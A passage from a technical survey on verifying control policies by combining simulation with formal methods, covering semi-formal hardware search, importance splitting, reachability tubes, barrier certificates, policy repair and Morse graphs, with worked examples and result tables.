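On the Viper, the complete search got only four steps from the start before it ran out of time, while saturated simulation reached 60 steps. Saturated simulation can still miss combinations, because it may discard the only state that leads to them.

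Their other method, retrograde analysis, works backwards from the bad states, computing every state that can lead to one in one step, then in two, and so on until memory runs short. Random simulation then only has to hit this larger target. In the example with six disturbances, the tester would compute the dangerous states once and then need about 100 runs of 1,000 steps, with no search after each run. For a neural policy, the backward computation usually gives only an over-approximation. A run that enters the larger target may therefore be harmless, and the tester would need a forward search from the state where it entered to find out.

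In June 1999, Ganai, Aziz and Kuehlmann presented their work on combining simulation with exact methods, according to *SIVA Related Publications*, the project's list of papers. The best account of their program SIVA is *Automatic Lighthouse Generation for Directed State Space Search*, by Yalagandula, Singhal and Aziz. The user gives SIVA a list of targets, each a value that some point in the circuit should take. SIVA first applies random inputs to the initial state and crosses off any targets it hits. It then uses an exact solver to look for a single input that would hit a remaining target in the next step. If this fails, SIVA picks one of the states it has reached and repeats the process from there.

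The solver is necessary because a chip can have too many possible inputs to try one by one. One circuit that Yalagandula and colleagues tested has 49 input bits, so it has 2⁴⁹ (about 560 trillion) possible inputs per step. SIVA limits the solver's search time and memory. If the solver reaches either limit, the result for that state is inconclusive.

*Smart simulation using collaborative formal and simulation engines* (Ho, Shiple and colleagues, 2000) describes a program called Ketchum. The user names signals of interest, and Ketchum tries to produce as many combinations of their values as possible and to prove that others are unreachable. It uses a commercial simulator to reach states deep in the design. Its other techniques, listed in *Using a Hardware Model Checker to Verify Software*, include exact solvers and symbolic search through sets of states.

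Ho and colleagues report that Ketchum handled circuits with more than 4,500 latches and 170,000 gates, reached six times as many combinations as random simulation in the best case, and identified most of the unreachable ones. These results may not carry over to other kinds of system. *Using a Hardware Model Checker to Verify Software* translated C programs into circuits, and its results suggested that these circuits were harder for Ketchum than the hardware it was designed for.

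In *A Survey of Hybrid Techniques for Functional Verification*, Bhadra, Abadir and colleagues report that SIVA achieved better coverage than simulation or symbolic search alone. They also point out that a combination of an exact method and an incomplete one is always incomplete.

### Choosing where to start

A short exact search can find a failure only if it starts near one. *Semi-Formal Verification* (Mony, 2020) gives the example of a queue that might overflow. An exact search from the empty queue can't cover enough steps to fill it, and random simulation is unlikely to fill it. But simulation can easily fill a quarter of the queue, and an exact search from there can find the overflow.

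The tester usually doesn't know which states are near a failure. One option is to start the search from states that are rare among those visited so far, because ordinary runs are unlikely to have explored what follows them. The patent *Selection of initial states for formal verification* (Mulam, Sathianathan and colleagues, 2008) describes a method that picks a small subset of the simulated states, using criteria such as a signal generated during simulation.

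Another option is to start from the state that looks most like a failure. Yuan and colleagues measured this by counting the latches that differ between a state and the target. Bhadra and colleagues warn that this count can mislead the search, since states that differ in only a few latches may be many steps apart. Similarly, a robot can be 10 centimetres from a person but many steps from reaching them because there is a wall between them.

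SIVA's users can also specify intermediate targets, called lighthouses. Yalagandula and colleagues give an example in which latch a becomes 1 only on input 49, latch b only on input 21, and latch c only on input 131 when a and b are already 1. Inputs range from 0 to 255, so three random inputs have a one in 16.8 million chance of being the right ones in the right order. A one-step solver can't set c until a and b are both 1, but if a = 1 and b = 1 are lighthouses, it can find the three inputs one at a time.

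Yalagandula and colleagues also generate lighthouses automatically. If latch l can change to 1 only when latch m was 1 in the previous step, m = 1 becomes a lighthouse for l = 1. The program works backwards through such conditions to put the lighthouses in order. This preparation can take a long time. For a decompression chip with 10,333 latches, one stage took 6,097 seconds on a 450 MHz computer.

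Their tests also show how much the choice of starting state matters. The original SIVA picked at random among the states it had reached. A modified version that picked newly reached states hit all five targets in a controller with 75 latches, even without lighthouses. In a larger circuit that contained the same controller, the modified version reached only the first target because it had many other paths to follow.

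For a robot, a lighthouse could be an event that must happen before the failure, such as touching the clutter before getting stuck in it. Other search methods can also supply starting points. Mazouni and colleagues describe genetic algorithms that combine and alter test cases for learned policies and keep the most promising ones. A tester could then start an exact search from states along the resulting runs.

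### Choosing how deep to search

In the example with four disturbances, each extra step of depth multiplies the work by about four. Searching from one state takes 5,460 simulated steps at depth 6, 87,380 at depth 8 and 1.4 million at depth 10. With the 1.4 million steps needed for one search to depth 10, the tester could search to depth 6 from 256 states. The deeper search is better only if the tester has good reason to think the state is near a failure.

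The search takes less work if the program detects when different sequences lead to the same state. If the state depends on how many times each disturbance occurs but not on the order, there are 210 distinct states within six steps instead of 5,461. Exact repeats are rare, however, when the states are continuous. With continuous disturbances, the search must also either reduce them to a finite list, which weakens the proof, or propagate sets for a few steps.

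Mony describes judging whether a search is deep enough as "more Art than Science". He advises defining events that can only happen deep in the state space and checking that the program reaches them. If it doesn't, there is little reason to think it would have found a failure at a similar depth.

### Restarting from saved states

Dill, Estrada and colleagues (2001) patented a method that simulates a circuit on a test input and then automatically restores the simulation's earlier state (*Method for automatically searching for functional defects in a description of a circuit*). For a robot, the saved state must include the policy's internal memory and any delayed commands. If the simulator restores the robot's position but not the policy's memory, the search may find a failure that no real run could produce.

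The exact search and the simulation may also use different models, which can disagree. *An experience of complex design validation* describes a method that avoids this by using exact engines on a single model throughout. A robot tester can avoid it by using the same simulator for both the runs and the search.

### Importance splitting for rare events

Saved states can also help to estimate the probability of a rare event. In importance splitting, the analyst divides the path to the event into levels, such as distances of 50, 20 and 10 centimetres from a wall and then contact:

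1. Simulate N runs from the start and record the fraction p₁ that reach the first level. Save the state in which each of these runs first reaches it.
2. Start N new runs from the saved states, with fresh random disturbances, and record the fraction p₂ that reach the second level.
3. Repeat until the last level, which is the event itself, and multiply the fractions.

Suppose an event has probability one in a million, and splitting uses six levels, each reached from the previous one with probability 0.1. With 1,000 runs per level, splitting takes 6,000 partial runs. If the chance of reaching the next level is the same from every saved state, the standard error is about 23 per cent of the true probability. Ordinary simulation would need about 18.5 million runs for the same accuracy. Unlike importance sampling, splitting changes only where runs begin, not the probabilities of the disturbances.

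Splitting works only if the levels show progress towards the event. In the example with six disturbances, it helps if each correct disturbance visibly brings the robot closer to failure. If nothing changes until the sixth, the analyst has no levels to use, but exact search still finds the failure. Splitting is better when the failure takes hundreds of steps to develop, which is too deep for an exact search. Splitting doesn't prove that no failure exists, and it can't be used if the closed loop has no randomness, because every restart would repeat the same run.

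### RampoNN

*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) runs reachability analysis first and uses the result to decide where simulation should look for failures. Its controllers are short hand-written programs, not learned policies. It uses neural networks to model the physical system and the safety requirement.

A program with k branches can follow kᴴ different sequences of branches over H steps. With four branches and ten steps, that is about a million sequences. RampoNN searches them as a tree:

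1. For each branch, a solver finds the lowest and highest control signal that the branch can produce.
2. Starting with the first branches, RampoNN encloses the states that can follow and computes bounds on their robustness value ρ, which is negative for a violation.
3. If the lower bound is above zero, every continuation is safe and RampoNN discards that part of the tree. If the upper bound is below zero, it marks that part as unsafe. Otherwise, it goes one step deeper.
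4. A search program called S-TaLiRo simulates the remaining sequences and looks for a run with negative ρ.

The safe verdicts depend on a known bound on the error of the network that models the physics. RampoNN enlarges its sets by this bound at each step. S-TaLiRo uses random search, so it can miss a violation in the remaining sequences.

RampoNN needs tight bounds, because with loose ones it would discard almost nothing. Tsujio and colleagues therefore use networks whose units compute polynomials in Bernstein form. Such a polynomial always lies between its smallest and largest coefficients, which makes its range easy to bound. For the largest of these networks in the engine benchmark, the enclosure was about 20 times as large as the set found by sampling. The main text gives the difference as 19 per cent, but the table of results gives 1,900.82 per cent, which the volumes listed there confirm.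 The enclosure for a ReLU network of similar size was about 18,700 times as large as the sampled set.

The two benchmarks were a water tank whose water must not rise above a set level and a car engine that must not exceed limits on speed and revolutions at the same time. Tsujio and colleagues varied H from 2 to 10 and stopped each program after three hours.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| S-TaLiRo alone | timed out, no deep violations |
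| RampoNN with ReLU networks | timed out, no violations |
| Rampo, an earlier tree search, with S-TaLiRo | searched the whole tree, found a few violations |
| RampoNN | found the most violations, including deep ones in the engine that the others missed |

The abstract reports an acceleration of "up to 98.27%". If this means a reduction in running time, RampoNN was up to 58 times as fast as the method it was compared with, which the paper does not name.

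Tsujio and colleagues also used RampoNN to repair the engine controller. RampoNN found a violation in the first version within 0.667 minutes. The second version added a rule for high speeds, and RampoNN found a new violation in the switch to that rule. It found none in the third version after 17 minutes. However, the listing for the third version is the same as that for the engine benchmark, in which RampoNN had found violations. They do not explain why the results differ.

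RampoNN would need changes to work on a neural policy, which has no short list of program branches. If the policy chooses among a few discrete actions, each action could serve as a branch, and a network verifier could find the states in which the policy chooses it. Racetrack's nine actions would give about 3.5 billion sequences over ten steps, so the method would have to discard large parts of the tree of sequences early. None of the experiments on chips or hand-written controllers tests whether the bounds for a neural policy would be tight enough to do this.

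## Turning simulated runs into proved regions

A simulated run proves what happens from one starting state. Nearby starting states usually lead to similar runs, so an analyst who can bound how far two runs drift apart can turn one simulation into a proof about a region of starting states.

### A tube around a run

Take a closed loop in continuous time, dx/dt = F(x), with no disturbances. Suppose F has a Lipschitz constant L, so F(x) and F(y) never differ by more than L times the distance between x and y. If two runs are a distance D apart, that distance can then grow at a rate of at most L × D. The fastest growth this allows is exponential, so two runs that start a distance d apart are at most

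e^(LT) · d

apart at time T. Every run that starts within d of the simulated one therefore stays inside a tube around it, whose radius grows from d to e^(LT)·d. With d = 0.01 metres and LT = 3, the final radius is 20.1 × 0.01, or about 0.2 metres.

Disturbances widen the tube. If they can change the rate of motion by up to w between one run and another, D grows at a rate of at most L × D + w, and the final radius becomes

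e^(LT) · d + (w/L)(e^(LT) − 1).

With L = 1 per second, T = 3 seconds and w = 0.01 metres per second, the second term adds 0.19 metres and nearly doubles the radius. The analyst must also add the simulator's numerical error.

To sort the starts into safe and unsafe ones, the analyst repeats a simple loop:

1. Cover the allowed starts with small boxes and simulate a run from the centre of each.
2. Build a tube around each run that is wide enough for its whole box.
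3. Mark a box safe if its tube contains no bad states, and unsafe if at some moment the tube's entire cross-section lies among the bad states. Leave it undecided otherwise.
4. Split each undecided box and repeat the process for the pieces, down to some minimum size.

Suppose a run ends 0.15 metres from a wall. A tube with a final radius of 0.2 metres overlaps the wall, so the box is undecided. Halving d reduces the radius to 0.1 metres, which proves the smaller box safe. If the run hits the wall, it is a witness for the collision, but its box can still be undecided because some neighbouring runs may miss. Step 4 needs a minimum size because a box on the border between safe and unsafe starts stays undecided however often the program splits it.

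In *NeuralExplorer* (2020), Goyal and Duggirala cite work of this kind going back to Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler's *Systematic Simulation Using Sensitivity Analysis* (2007), and name C2E2 and DryVR as two of the best-known programs. They warn that the number of runs may grow exponentially with the number of state variables. For example, suppose each starting value can vary by 0.1 in either direction, LT = 3, and the tubes must have a radius of at most 0.1. The loop then needs 441 runs for two state variables and 86 million for six.

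### Getting a bound on the growth

The factor e^(LT) is often far too large. In the earlier example F(x) = −x, a starting distance of 0.01 shrinks to 0.0005 after 3 seconds, while the bound for L = 1 allows it to grow to 0.2. Any proved upper limit on the growth factor gives a valid tube, and a smaller limit greatly reduces the splitting needed.

With only a simulator, the analyst can estimate the growth factor from pairs of runs. If the distance between runs grows by a factor of at most 4 in 999 random pairs, the chance that it grows by more in the next random pair is at most one in 1,000, averaged over possible samples. A tube built with this factor isn't a proof because, as with a sampled Lipschitz constant, the sample may miss the few pairs that separate fastest, such as those on either side of a sudden change in the policy's action.

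The exact bound also fails at such a change, because a function that jumps has no Lipschitz constant. In the corridor, slips of 3.99 and 4.01 centimetres lead to different routes, so no tube of useful width contains both runs. The analyst has to split the range of slips at such jumps and treat each side separately, as in set propagation.

### Regions in which the policy stays on the same linear pieces

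For a ReLU network, a program can find where the behaviour changes by itself, because the network consists of linear pieces. If the dynamics do too, every start whose run passes through the same sequence of pieces follows the same formula. Sadraddini, Shen and Bastani, in *Polytopic Trees for Verification of Learning-Based Controllers*, use this to expand a run into a region without any approximation:

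1. Pick a random state that is not yet classified.
2. Simulate from it until the run enters the goal or a region already proved safe, or until it leaves the allowed states or enters a region already proved unsafe.
3. Record which linear piece applied at each step.
4. Find a region around the start whose runs all pass through the same pieces and end in the same safe or unsafe region. This is a convex optimisation problem, which standard solvers handle efficiently.
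5. Add that region, and the regions it passes through, to the safe or unsafe set.

The two-unit policy moves the cart from x to 0.4x if x is between 0 and 1 metre, and from x to 0.6x − 0.2 if x is above 1. The goal is the stretch from 0 to 0.2 metres. A run from 1.8 metres goes to 0.88, then 0.352, then 0.141, which is in the goal. Every start between 1 and 2 metres follows the same formulas in the same order. These starts fill the stretch from 0.4 to 1 after one step and from 0.16 to 0.4 after two, and are in the goal after three. The starting stretch, the two later stretches and the goal together cover 0 to 2 metres, so this one run is enough to prove that the cart reaches the goal from anywhere in that range. By contrast, propagating a single box could not even prove that the cart stays to the right of the centre for one step.

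Left of the centre, both units output zero and the cart never moves. It neither reaches the goal nor leaves the track, so those states are never classified. Sadraddini and colleagues found that neural policies can create such traps by accident.

In a test on an inverted pendulum that could bounce off a wall, the safe region spread outwards from the goal and the unsafe region spread inwards from the limits of the allowed states. If a state belongs to the largest possible safe or unsafe region, the probability that the algorithm classifies it provably approaches 1 as the algorithm keeps running. The algorithm proves each region as it adds it, so the analyst can stop at any time.

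The method requires a deterministic closed loop made of linear pieces. The amount of computation it needs depends on how many sequences of pieces occur, although the program computes each piece only when a run enters it.

### Learning how the endpoint depends on the start

Tubes require a bound on how sensitive a run is to its start. Goyal and Duggirala instead train a second neural network to predict this sensitivity, and use it to steer the search for witnesses. Let ξ(x, t) be the state at time t of the run that starts at x. The sensitivity to a shift v in the start is

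Φ(x, v, t) = ξ(x + v, t) − ξ(x, t).

The inverse sensitivity is the change in the starting state needed to move the state at time t by a given amount. If a cart halves its distance from the centre at every step, moving its position after three steps by 1 centimetre requires moving its starting position by 8 centimetres.

NeuralExplorer trains a network on 30 to 50 simulated runs to predict the inverse sensitivity, using every pair of runs as a training example. To reach a target state at time t, it simulates a run from a random start, measures the gap to the target, shifts the start as the network predicts, and simulates again. After five rounds, the remaining gap was between 3 and 12 per cent of the original for the mountain car and between 2 and 13 per cent for a quadrotor.

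The paper's conclusion puts the relative error of the learned functions below 20 per cent, but its results list errors of 70 per cent for the mountain car's inverse sensitivity and 46 per cent for a genetic model's. The search still got close to its targets because each new simulation corrects the last prediction.

Its successor is *NExG*, by Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala. The network in NExG learns only small shifts and predicts only their direction, which cut training time by up to 60 per cent. The program moves the endpoint a fraction s of the gap at a time and simulates again after every p moves. Goyal and colleagues compared the two programs on 20 systems with neural controllers. These are five of them, with averages over 250 searches:

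| System | State variables | NeuralExplorer: runs, gap left | NExG: runs, gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 18, 5.5% | 5, 1.4% |
| Unicycle | 4 | 30, 11.4% | 13, 2.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 4 | 29, 22.5% | 6, 2.2% |
| Double pendulum, second controller | 4 | 26, 12.7% | 8, 3.7% |
| Cruise control, ten-layer controller | 6 | 30, 5.4% | 17, 1.6% |

With a perfect prediction, each simulation would multiply the gap by 1 − sp. In one test, the gap had to shrink from 0.39 to 0.004. At a reduction of 1 per cent per simulation, the formula gives 456 simulations, and the program took 418. At 10 per cent, the formula gives 44, and the program took 41.

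Goyal and colleagues also prove that the search converges with an imperfect network if the network's relative error is below η₁/η₂ everywhere. Here η₁ and η₂ are the smallest and largest factors by which the distance between two runs can change by time t. If the analyst knows only that LT = 3, these factors could be as far apart as e^(−3) and e^3, so the error would have to be below 0.25 per cent to guarantee convergence. The networks' average errors were between 4 and 17 per cent. The theorem can still apply to systems in which all distances change at similar rates, but Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the factors are hard to obtain in practice. They also warn that the search can fail badly on chaotic systems.

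A witness is valid even if the network is inaccurate, because NExG simulates the real closed loop before it reports success. A failed search does not prove that the target is unreachable. In one experiment, Goyal and colleagues drew a box around the estimated reachable set of a system with two state variables and picked 200 random targets in the box. NExG came within 0.004 of 137 of them. For most of the other 63, the best start it found lay on the edge of the starting set, which suggests that those targets can be reached only from starts outside the set. Proving this would require an over-approximation.

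They also used NExG to look for safety violations. On cruise control with a three-layer controller, it needed 15 runs on average and ended with an average robustness of −0.001, which is a violation. S-TaLiRo used all of its 150 runs and ended at 0.10, which is safe. NExG's 15 runs exclude the 440 simulated to train its network, so for a single question S-TaLiRo needed fewer runs in total, although it did not find the violation. NExG can reuse the same network for other targets, so the training runs matter less when the analyst has many questions.

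### Guessing a certificate and checking it exactly

A tube covers a run only up to time T. To cover unlimited time, the analyst can guess an inductive invariant from simulated runs and have a solver check it. An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every allowed start, contains no bad states, and has no step leading out of it. A run that starts inside the set can never reach a bad state, because it would have to leave the set first, which the third condition rules out.

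A barrier function B describes such a set by assigning a number to every state. If g(x, w) is the next state under disturbance w, the conditions are:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every allowed start x
- B(x) > 0 for every bad state x
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(g(x, w)) ≤ 0 for every allowed w.

The cart from the earlier example halves its distance from the centre and then shifts by up to 0.1 metres, so g(x, w) = 0.5x + w. It starts within 0.1 metres of the centre, and there are walls at 0.25 metres on both sides. The simulated runs all stay within 0.17 metres, so the program guesses B(x) = |x| − 0.17. This satisfies the first two conditions. For the third, the solver looks for a position within 0.17 metres and a disturbance within 0.1 metres that lead outside that range. It finds x = 0.17 and w = 0.1, which lead to 0.185 metres.

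This counterexample shows only that the guessed set was too small, not that the cart is unsafe. The program adds 0.185 to the positions that B must include and guesses again, with B(x) = |x| − 0.22. The farthest next position is now 0.5 × 0.22 + 0.1 = 0.21, which is less than 0.22, so the solver finds no counterexample. The cart will therefore never hit a wall, whatever the sequence of disturbances.

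With more state variables, the right shape for B is much harder to guess. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes using a neural network as B. A learner trains the network on sampled states, with a penalty wherever it breaks one of the conditions. An SMT solver, a program that finds numbers satisfying a set of formulas or proves that none exist, then checks the conditions over the whole state space. Each counterexample becomes new training data. FOSSIL, a program from Abate's group, automates this loop and can design a controller at the same time.

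The final guarantee comes from the solver, so the learner doesn't have to be reliable. But the solver needs a full model of the closed loop, and its checks become harder as the model grows. Abate mentions a later variant by Rickard and colleagues that drops the solver and uses the training samples to assess the certificate. It handles larger systems and needs no model, but its guarantee is statistical.

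To prove that every run reaches its goal, we can use a function that falls at every step until the run gets there. For a random system, suppose a function B is never negative, is at least 1 in every failure state, and has an expected value that never rises from one step to the next. The probability of ever failing is then at most the value of B at the start. In the four-state example with the policy that picks a0, we can set B to 0.2 in state 0, 0.25 in state 1, 0 at the goal and 1 at the failure. The expected next value is 0.175 from state 0 and 0.2 from state 1, so B never rises on average. The probability of failure from state 0 is therefore at most 0.2, compared with an exact value of 0.14.

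A certificate rules out behaviours but does not list those that remain. The cart's invariant includes the position 0.21, which no run can reach, and a proof that the corridor robot never leaves the building would not show that it has three routes. Certificates can still help complete a list if the labelling has finitely many classes. If simulation finds witnesses for 15 of the 21 possible labels, a certificate against each of the other six proves that the list is complete. If the search for one of these certificates fails, that behaviour stays undecided, since a certificate may exist that the learner did not find.

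### Changing the policy until a proof succeeds

When a proof fails, the policy may be unsafe or the enclosure may just be too loose. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, avoid having to decide which by changing the policy until the proof works. Their method, ReachECO, derives the changes from failed set propagation, not from sampled runs. It works on policies that divide the state space into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each:

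1. Propagate boxes of states forward under the current policy until one of them might reach a bad state.
2. From each failing box, try other actions and follow their consequences. If none avoids the failure, go back one step and search from there.
3. Use a solver to combine the changes so that each cell has exactly one action and the policy stays close to the original.
4. Resume the propagation from the earliest step that the changes affect. Stop when every box of the next step lies inside the boxes of the current one, or at a set time limit.

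Working backward from a failure matters because the action that made it unavoidable often comes much earlier. For example, a car may already be going too fast for braking to help. If the process ends with the boxes from one step contained in those from the previous step, they form an inductive invariant and the proof holds for unlimited time.

One test used a simulated car whose policy had no failures in 1,000 runs, which puts an upper bound of about 0.3 per cent on the probability of failure. Set propagation could not prove the policy safe and found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO repaired the policy in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. Simulated runs hardly ever visited some of these cells, so the changes may have removed a rare failure or may only have made the enclosures easier to prove safe, and Kresse and colleagues do not establish which.

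For cruise control, ReachECO repaired five policies and proved each one safe for unlimited time, from starts that covered about 96 per cent of the region where safety is possible. This took about 2 seconds and changed 8 per cent of the cells when the program was given the states from which a collision is unavoidable. Retraining the same kind of policy on the failures instead took 25 seconds and changed 97 per cent. Without the information about unavoidable collisions, ReachECO took 19 seconds, and it was that fast only because it was set to try only full braking. On a smaller range of starts with 11 possible actions, the time rose from 3 seconds with this information to 163 seconds when the program was neither given it nor learned it during the run.

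They also repaired and certified three policies for a spacecraft docking benchmark from the ARCH competition. The programs entered in the competition have not settled that benchmark for its original network, but this is only a rough comparison because the repaired policies are of a type that is easier to verify.

Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO always stops and that any certificate it returns is valid. If some assignment of actions to cells can be proved safe with the same enclosures, an exhaustive search would find one, but they say such a search is usually too slow. All the tests used systems with few state variables.

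A repair also changes the policy, so the proof applies to the new version, and any list of behaviours compiled for the old one may be out of date. An analyst who wants to know how the original policy behaves still has to find out whether the suspected failure was real.

### Sampling the camera and proving the rest

All the exact checks described so far need a model of the whole closed loop. For a robot that steers by camera, the analyst usually has a good model of the motion but not of the images. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) therefore samples the part with no model and analyses the rest formally.

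One method treats the robot's camera and its neural network as a sensor that measures the robot's position with an unknown error. Runs of the closed loop give examples of this error. Conformal prediction uses these examples to bound the error, and set propagation then allows for every error within the bound, as it would for any other disturbance.

The bound has to hold for a whole run. In the earlier example of an aircraft that taxis by camera, the error set covered 99.68 per cent of individual errors. If errors were independent, a run with 90 images would have a 25 per cent chance of at least one error outside that set. Computing a separate bound for each of 90 steps, with a total failure probability of 5 per cent, would take at least 1,799 runs to give any finite bound.

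Geng and colleagues instead divide the state space into regions, since errors often depend on where the robot is:

1. Choose the regions using one set of runs. A genetic algorithm looks for borders that give tight bounds where the robot spends most time, especially early in the run.
2. In a separate set of runs, record the largest error that each run makes in each region.
3. Give each region a share of the allowed 5 per cent and compute its conformal bound from these largest errors.
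4. Propagate sets of states through the controller and the dynamics, using the bound of whichever region the set is in. If a set overlaps two regions, follow both cases.

They tested this on the mountain car with a network that estimates the car's position from blurred 400 by 600 pixel images. They used 500 runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the bounds and 2,000 to test them. The comparison method makes the bounds depend on time instead of position. The size in the table is the total width of the computed sets over 90 steps, so smaller is better.

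| Error bounds | Size of the sets | Verification time | Test runs within the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| By time, best version | 5.508 | 48 h | 94.2% |
| 2 regions | 9.845 | 116 h | 95.1% |
| 4 regions | 5.266 | 107 h | 95.4% |
| 7 regions | 4.360 | 256 h | 95.2% |

Using seven regions made the sets 21 per cent smaller than the best time-based bounds but took more than five times as long, because more borders mean more cases to follow. With only two regions, the sets were much larger than with the time-based method. Geng and colleagues also report smaller sets on a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers by LiDAR, a laser distance sensor. Their program can limit the number of cases by merging similar sets into one larger enclosure, which saves time but loosens the result.

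If the errors in a run stay within the bounds, the run is certain to stay within the computed sets at every step. The probability that the errors stay within the bounds is at least 95 per cent, averaged over both the calibration data and the new run. So if the computed sets contain no bad states and the model of the dynamics is right, the probability of failure is at most 5 per cent.

The 95 per cent guarantee applies across all starts together, not to each start separately. The overall figure can still be correct if 4 per cent of starts always produce an error outside the bounds, but a robot that begins at one of them has no protection. As with any conformal bound, the guarantee may no longer hold if the distribution of runs changes, for example because the lighting is different or an adversary chooses the start.

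In the corridor, 1,500 calibration runs would include only one or two visits to the side room, too few to bound the camera's errors there. When a region contains no data, Geng and colleagues suggest merging it with the neighbour that has the smallest bound. The combined guarantee remains valid because runs rarely enter such a region. But the program would then analyse the side room using error bounds measured in the corridor, and the sets it computes could be badly wrong for the one robot in 1,000 that goes in.

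## Mapping where a policy settles in the long run

An inductive invariant shows that a run stays in one region forever, but it doesn't show where in that region the run ends up. A robot that never leaves a room might stop at the goal, get stuck in a corner or keep circling a table. To list these outcomes, an analyst has to find the attractors of the closed loop and the starting states that lead to each one.

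For a closed loop without disturbances, let φ(x) be the state reached from x after a fixed time τ. If φ moves every state of a region N into the interior of N, then applying φ repeatedly to N gives a series of regions, each inside the last. The attractor is the set of states that belong to all of them. For the cart that halves its distance from the centre at every step, the interval from −1 to 1 metre shrinks to −0.5 to 0.5, then to −0.25 to 0.25, and so on, and 0 is the only position in every interval. An attractor can also be a closed path, such as the robot's circuit of the table. A region of attraction is a set of starting states whose runs all approach the same attractor.

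In *Data-driven Identification of Attractors Using Machine Learning* (2025), Gameiro, Gelb and colleagues explain that a region like N keeps its property if the dynamics change slightly, because φ moves it strictly inside itself. The same small change can drastically alter the motion on the attractor, so it is safer to look for regions that contain attractors than to compute the attractors exactly.

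### From short runs to a graph

Vieira, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *Morse Graphs*, find such regions for robot controllers as follows:

1. Divide the state space into cells by cutting the range of each variable into equal parts.
2. Simulate the closed loop for a short time τ from every corner of every cell.
3. Draw a ball of radius L × d/2 around each endpoint, where d is the longest distance across a cell and L is a Lipschitz constant of φ.
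4. Draw an arrow from each cell to every cell that one of its balls touches.
5. Find the recurrent sets, which are groups of cells that can all reach one another along the arrows. A single cell counts if it has an arrow to itself.
6. Keep only the recurrent sets, and record which of them can lead to which others. The result is the Morse graph.

Every point in a cell is at most d/2 from the nearest corner, so its endpoint is at most L × d/2 from that corner's endpoint. The arrows therefore lead to every cell a run could be in after time τ, and perhaps to some it could not reach in that time.

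Suppose a floor has five cells with these arrows:

| From cell | To cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | 2, 4 |
| 4 | 4, 5 |
| 5 | 4, 5 |

The recurrent sets are {1}, {2} and {4, 5}. Cell 3 is not recurrent because no arrow leads back to it. In the Morse graph, {2} leads to {1}, and {4, 5} is not connected to either. No arrow leaves {1} or {4, 5}, so these two are the attractor candidates. Each contains at least one attractor, but the graph does not show whether {4, 5} contains a resting point, a closed path or several separate attractors.

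In the graph, a run from cell 2 either enters cell 1 or stays in cell 2 forever. The arrow from cell 2 to itself, which represents staying, may be there only because the runs were too short. If the cell is 10 centimetres wide and the robot moves 4 centimetres in time τ, some runs end inside the cell, although every run would leave it within three such periods. Smaller cells or longer runs would then remove the arrow. If the cell contains a real resting point, at least one of the smaller cells will still have an arrow to itself.

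Cell 3 is undecided because it can lead to either attractor candidate. It may straddle the border between two regions of attraction, in which case a finer grid would assign most of it to one region or the other and leave a thin strip along the border undecided.

### Why short runs can prove something about unlimited time

If we check a run at intervals of τ, it always moves along an arrow. It can visit a cell outside the recurrent sets only once, and it can't return to a recurrent set it has left, because every cell along the way would then belong to that set. Since the number of cells is finite, every run must eventually stay in a single recurrent set. If only one recurrent set can be reached from a cell, every run from that cell settles in that set.

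The cart needs only five runs if we divide the track from −1 to 1 metre into four cells of 0.5 metres and simulate two steps from each corner. Two steps divide the distance from the centre by four, so L is 0.25 and the balls have a radius of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 metres. The runs from the corners of the cell between 0.5 and 1 end at 0.125 and 0.25. Their balls cover 0.0625 to 0.3125, so the only arrow from this cell leads to the cell between 0 and 0.5. The balls for that second cell cover −0.0625 to 0.1875, so its arrows lead to itself and to its neighbour on the other side of the centre.

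The left side is a mirror image, so the two inner cells form the only recurrent set. Five runs of two steps prove that the cart gets within 0.5 metres of the centre from anywhere on the track and is within that distance at every later check, but not that it approaches the centre itself. With cells half as wide, nine runs reduce the distance to 0.25 metres.

The result also depends on the run length τ. With one-step runs, L is 0.5 and the balls from the outer right cell reach 0.625, so that cell has an arrow to itself and remains unsettled. Vieira and colleagues explain that if τ is very short, every cell leads back to itself and the whole state space can become one attractor candidate. Long runs take more computation and can produce many more arrows, because neighbouring runs may move further apart.

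These proofs require a correct upper bound on L. If L is too small, an arrow may be missing, possibly one that leads to a failure. Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that in practice only an estimate of L is available, and suggest simulating from a fine enough grid of points within each cell instead. How fine the grid must be also depends on how fast nearby runs separate, so this does not remove the assumption. As with Lipschitz tubes, a policy that switches abruptly between actions may have no valid L.

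Chance events cause a different problem. In the corridor, wheel slips determine whether the robot settles at the goal or gets stuck in the side room. An analyst could draw arrows for every possible slip, but the starting cell would then lead to both outcomes, no matter how fine the grid is.

### Tests on classical and learned controllers

Vieira and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems: a pendulum, a car that cannot reverse, and an acrobot, which is a two-link arm with a motor only at the joint between the links. They used hand-designed controllers, including LQR, a standard formula that treats the system as linear near its goal, and neural networks trained by trial and error. A hybrid controller started with a learned policy and switched to LQR near the goal.

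The main comparison was with the Lyapunov Neural Network, which learns a function that decreases along every run towards the goal. The percentages below are shares of the true region of attraction, which the researchers estimated by running longer simulations from a dense grid of starting states. The other figures are numbers of simulated steps.

| System and controller | State variables | Lyapunov network | Morse graph |
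|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, LQR | 2 | 98%, 667 million | 97%, 6.6 million |
| Pendulum, learned | 2 | 30%, 342 million | 98.5%, 6.6 million |
| Car, LQR | 3 | 8%, 9.9 million | 0%, 520 million |
| Car, hand-designed (Corke) | 3 | 10%, 37.5 million | 87%, 13 million |
| Car, learned | 3 | 91%, 705 million | 100%, 520 million |
| Acrobot, LQR | 4 | 89%, 5.7 billion | 96%, 1.1 billion |
| Acrobot, hybrid | 4 | 14%, 533 million | 99%, 2.1 billion |

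The Morse graph did especially well on the learned pendulum controller. Two analytical methods could not handle the learned controllers because they need a formula for the controller. Vieira and colleagues report that the Morse graph needed one or two orders of magnitude fewer steps than the Lyapunov network, but only the pendulum results support this. In two cases, the Morse graph needed more steps.

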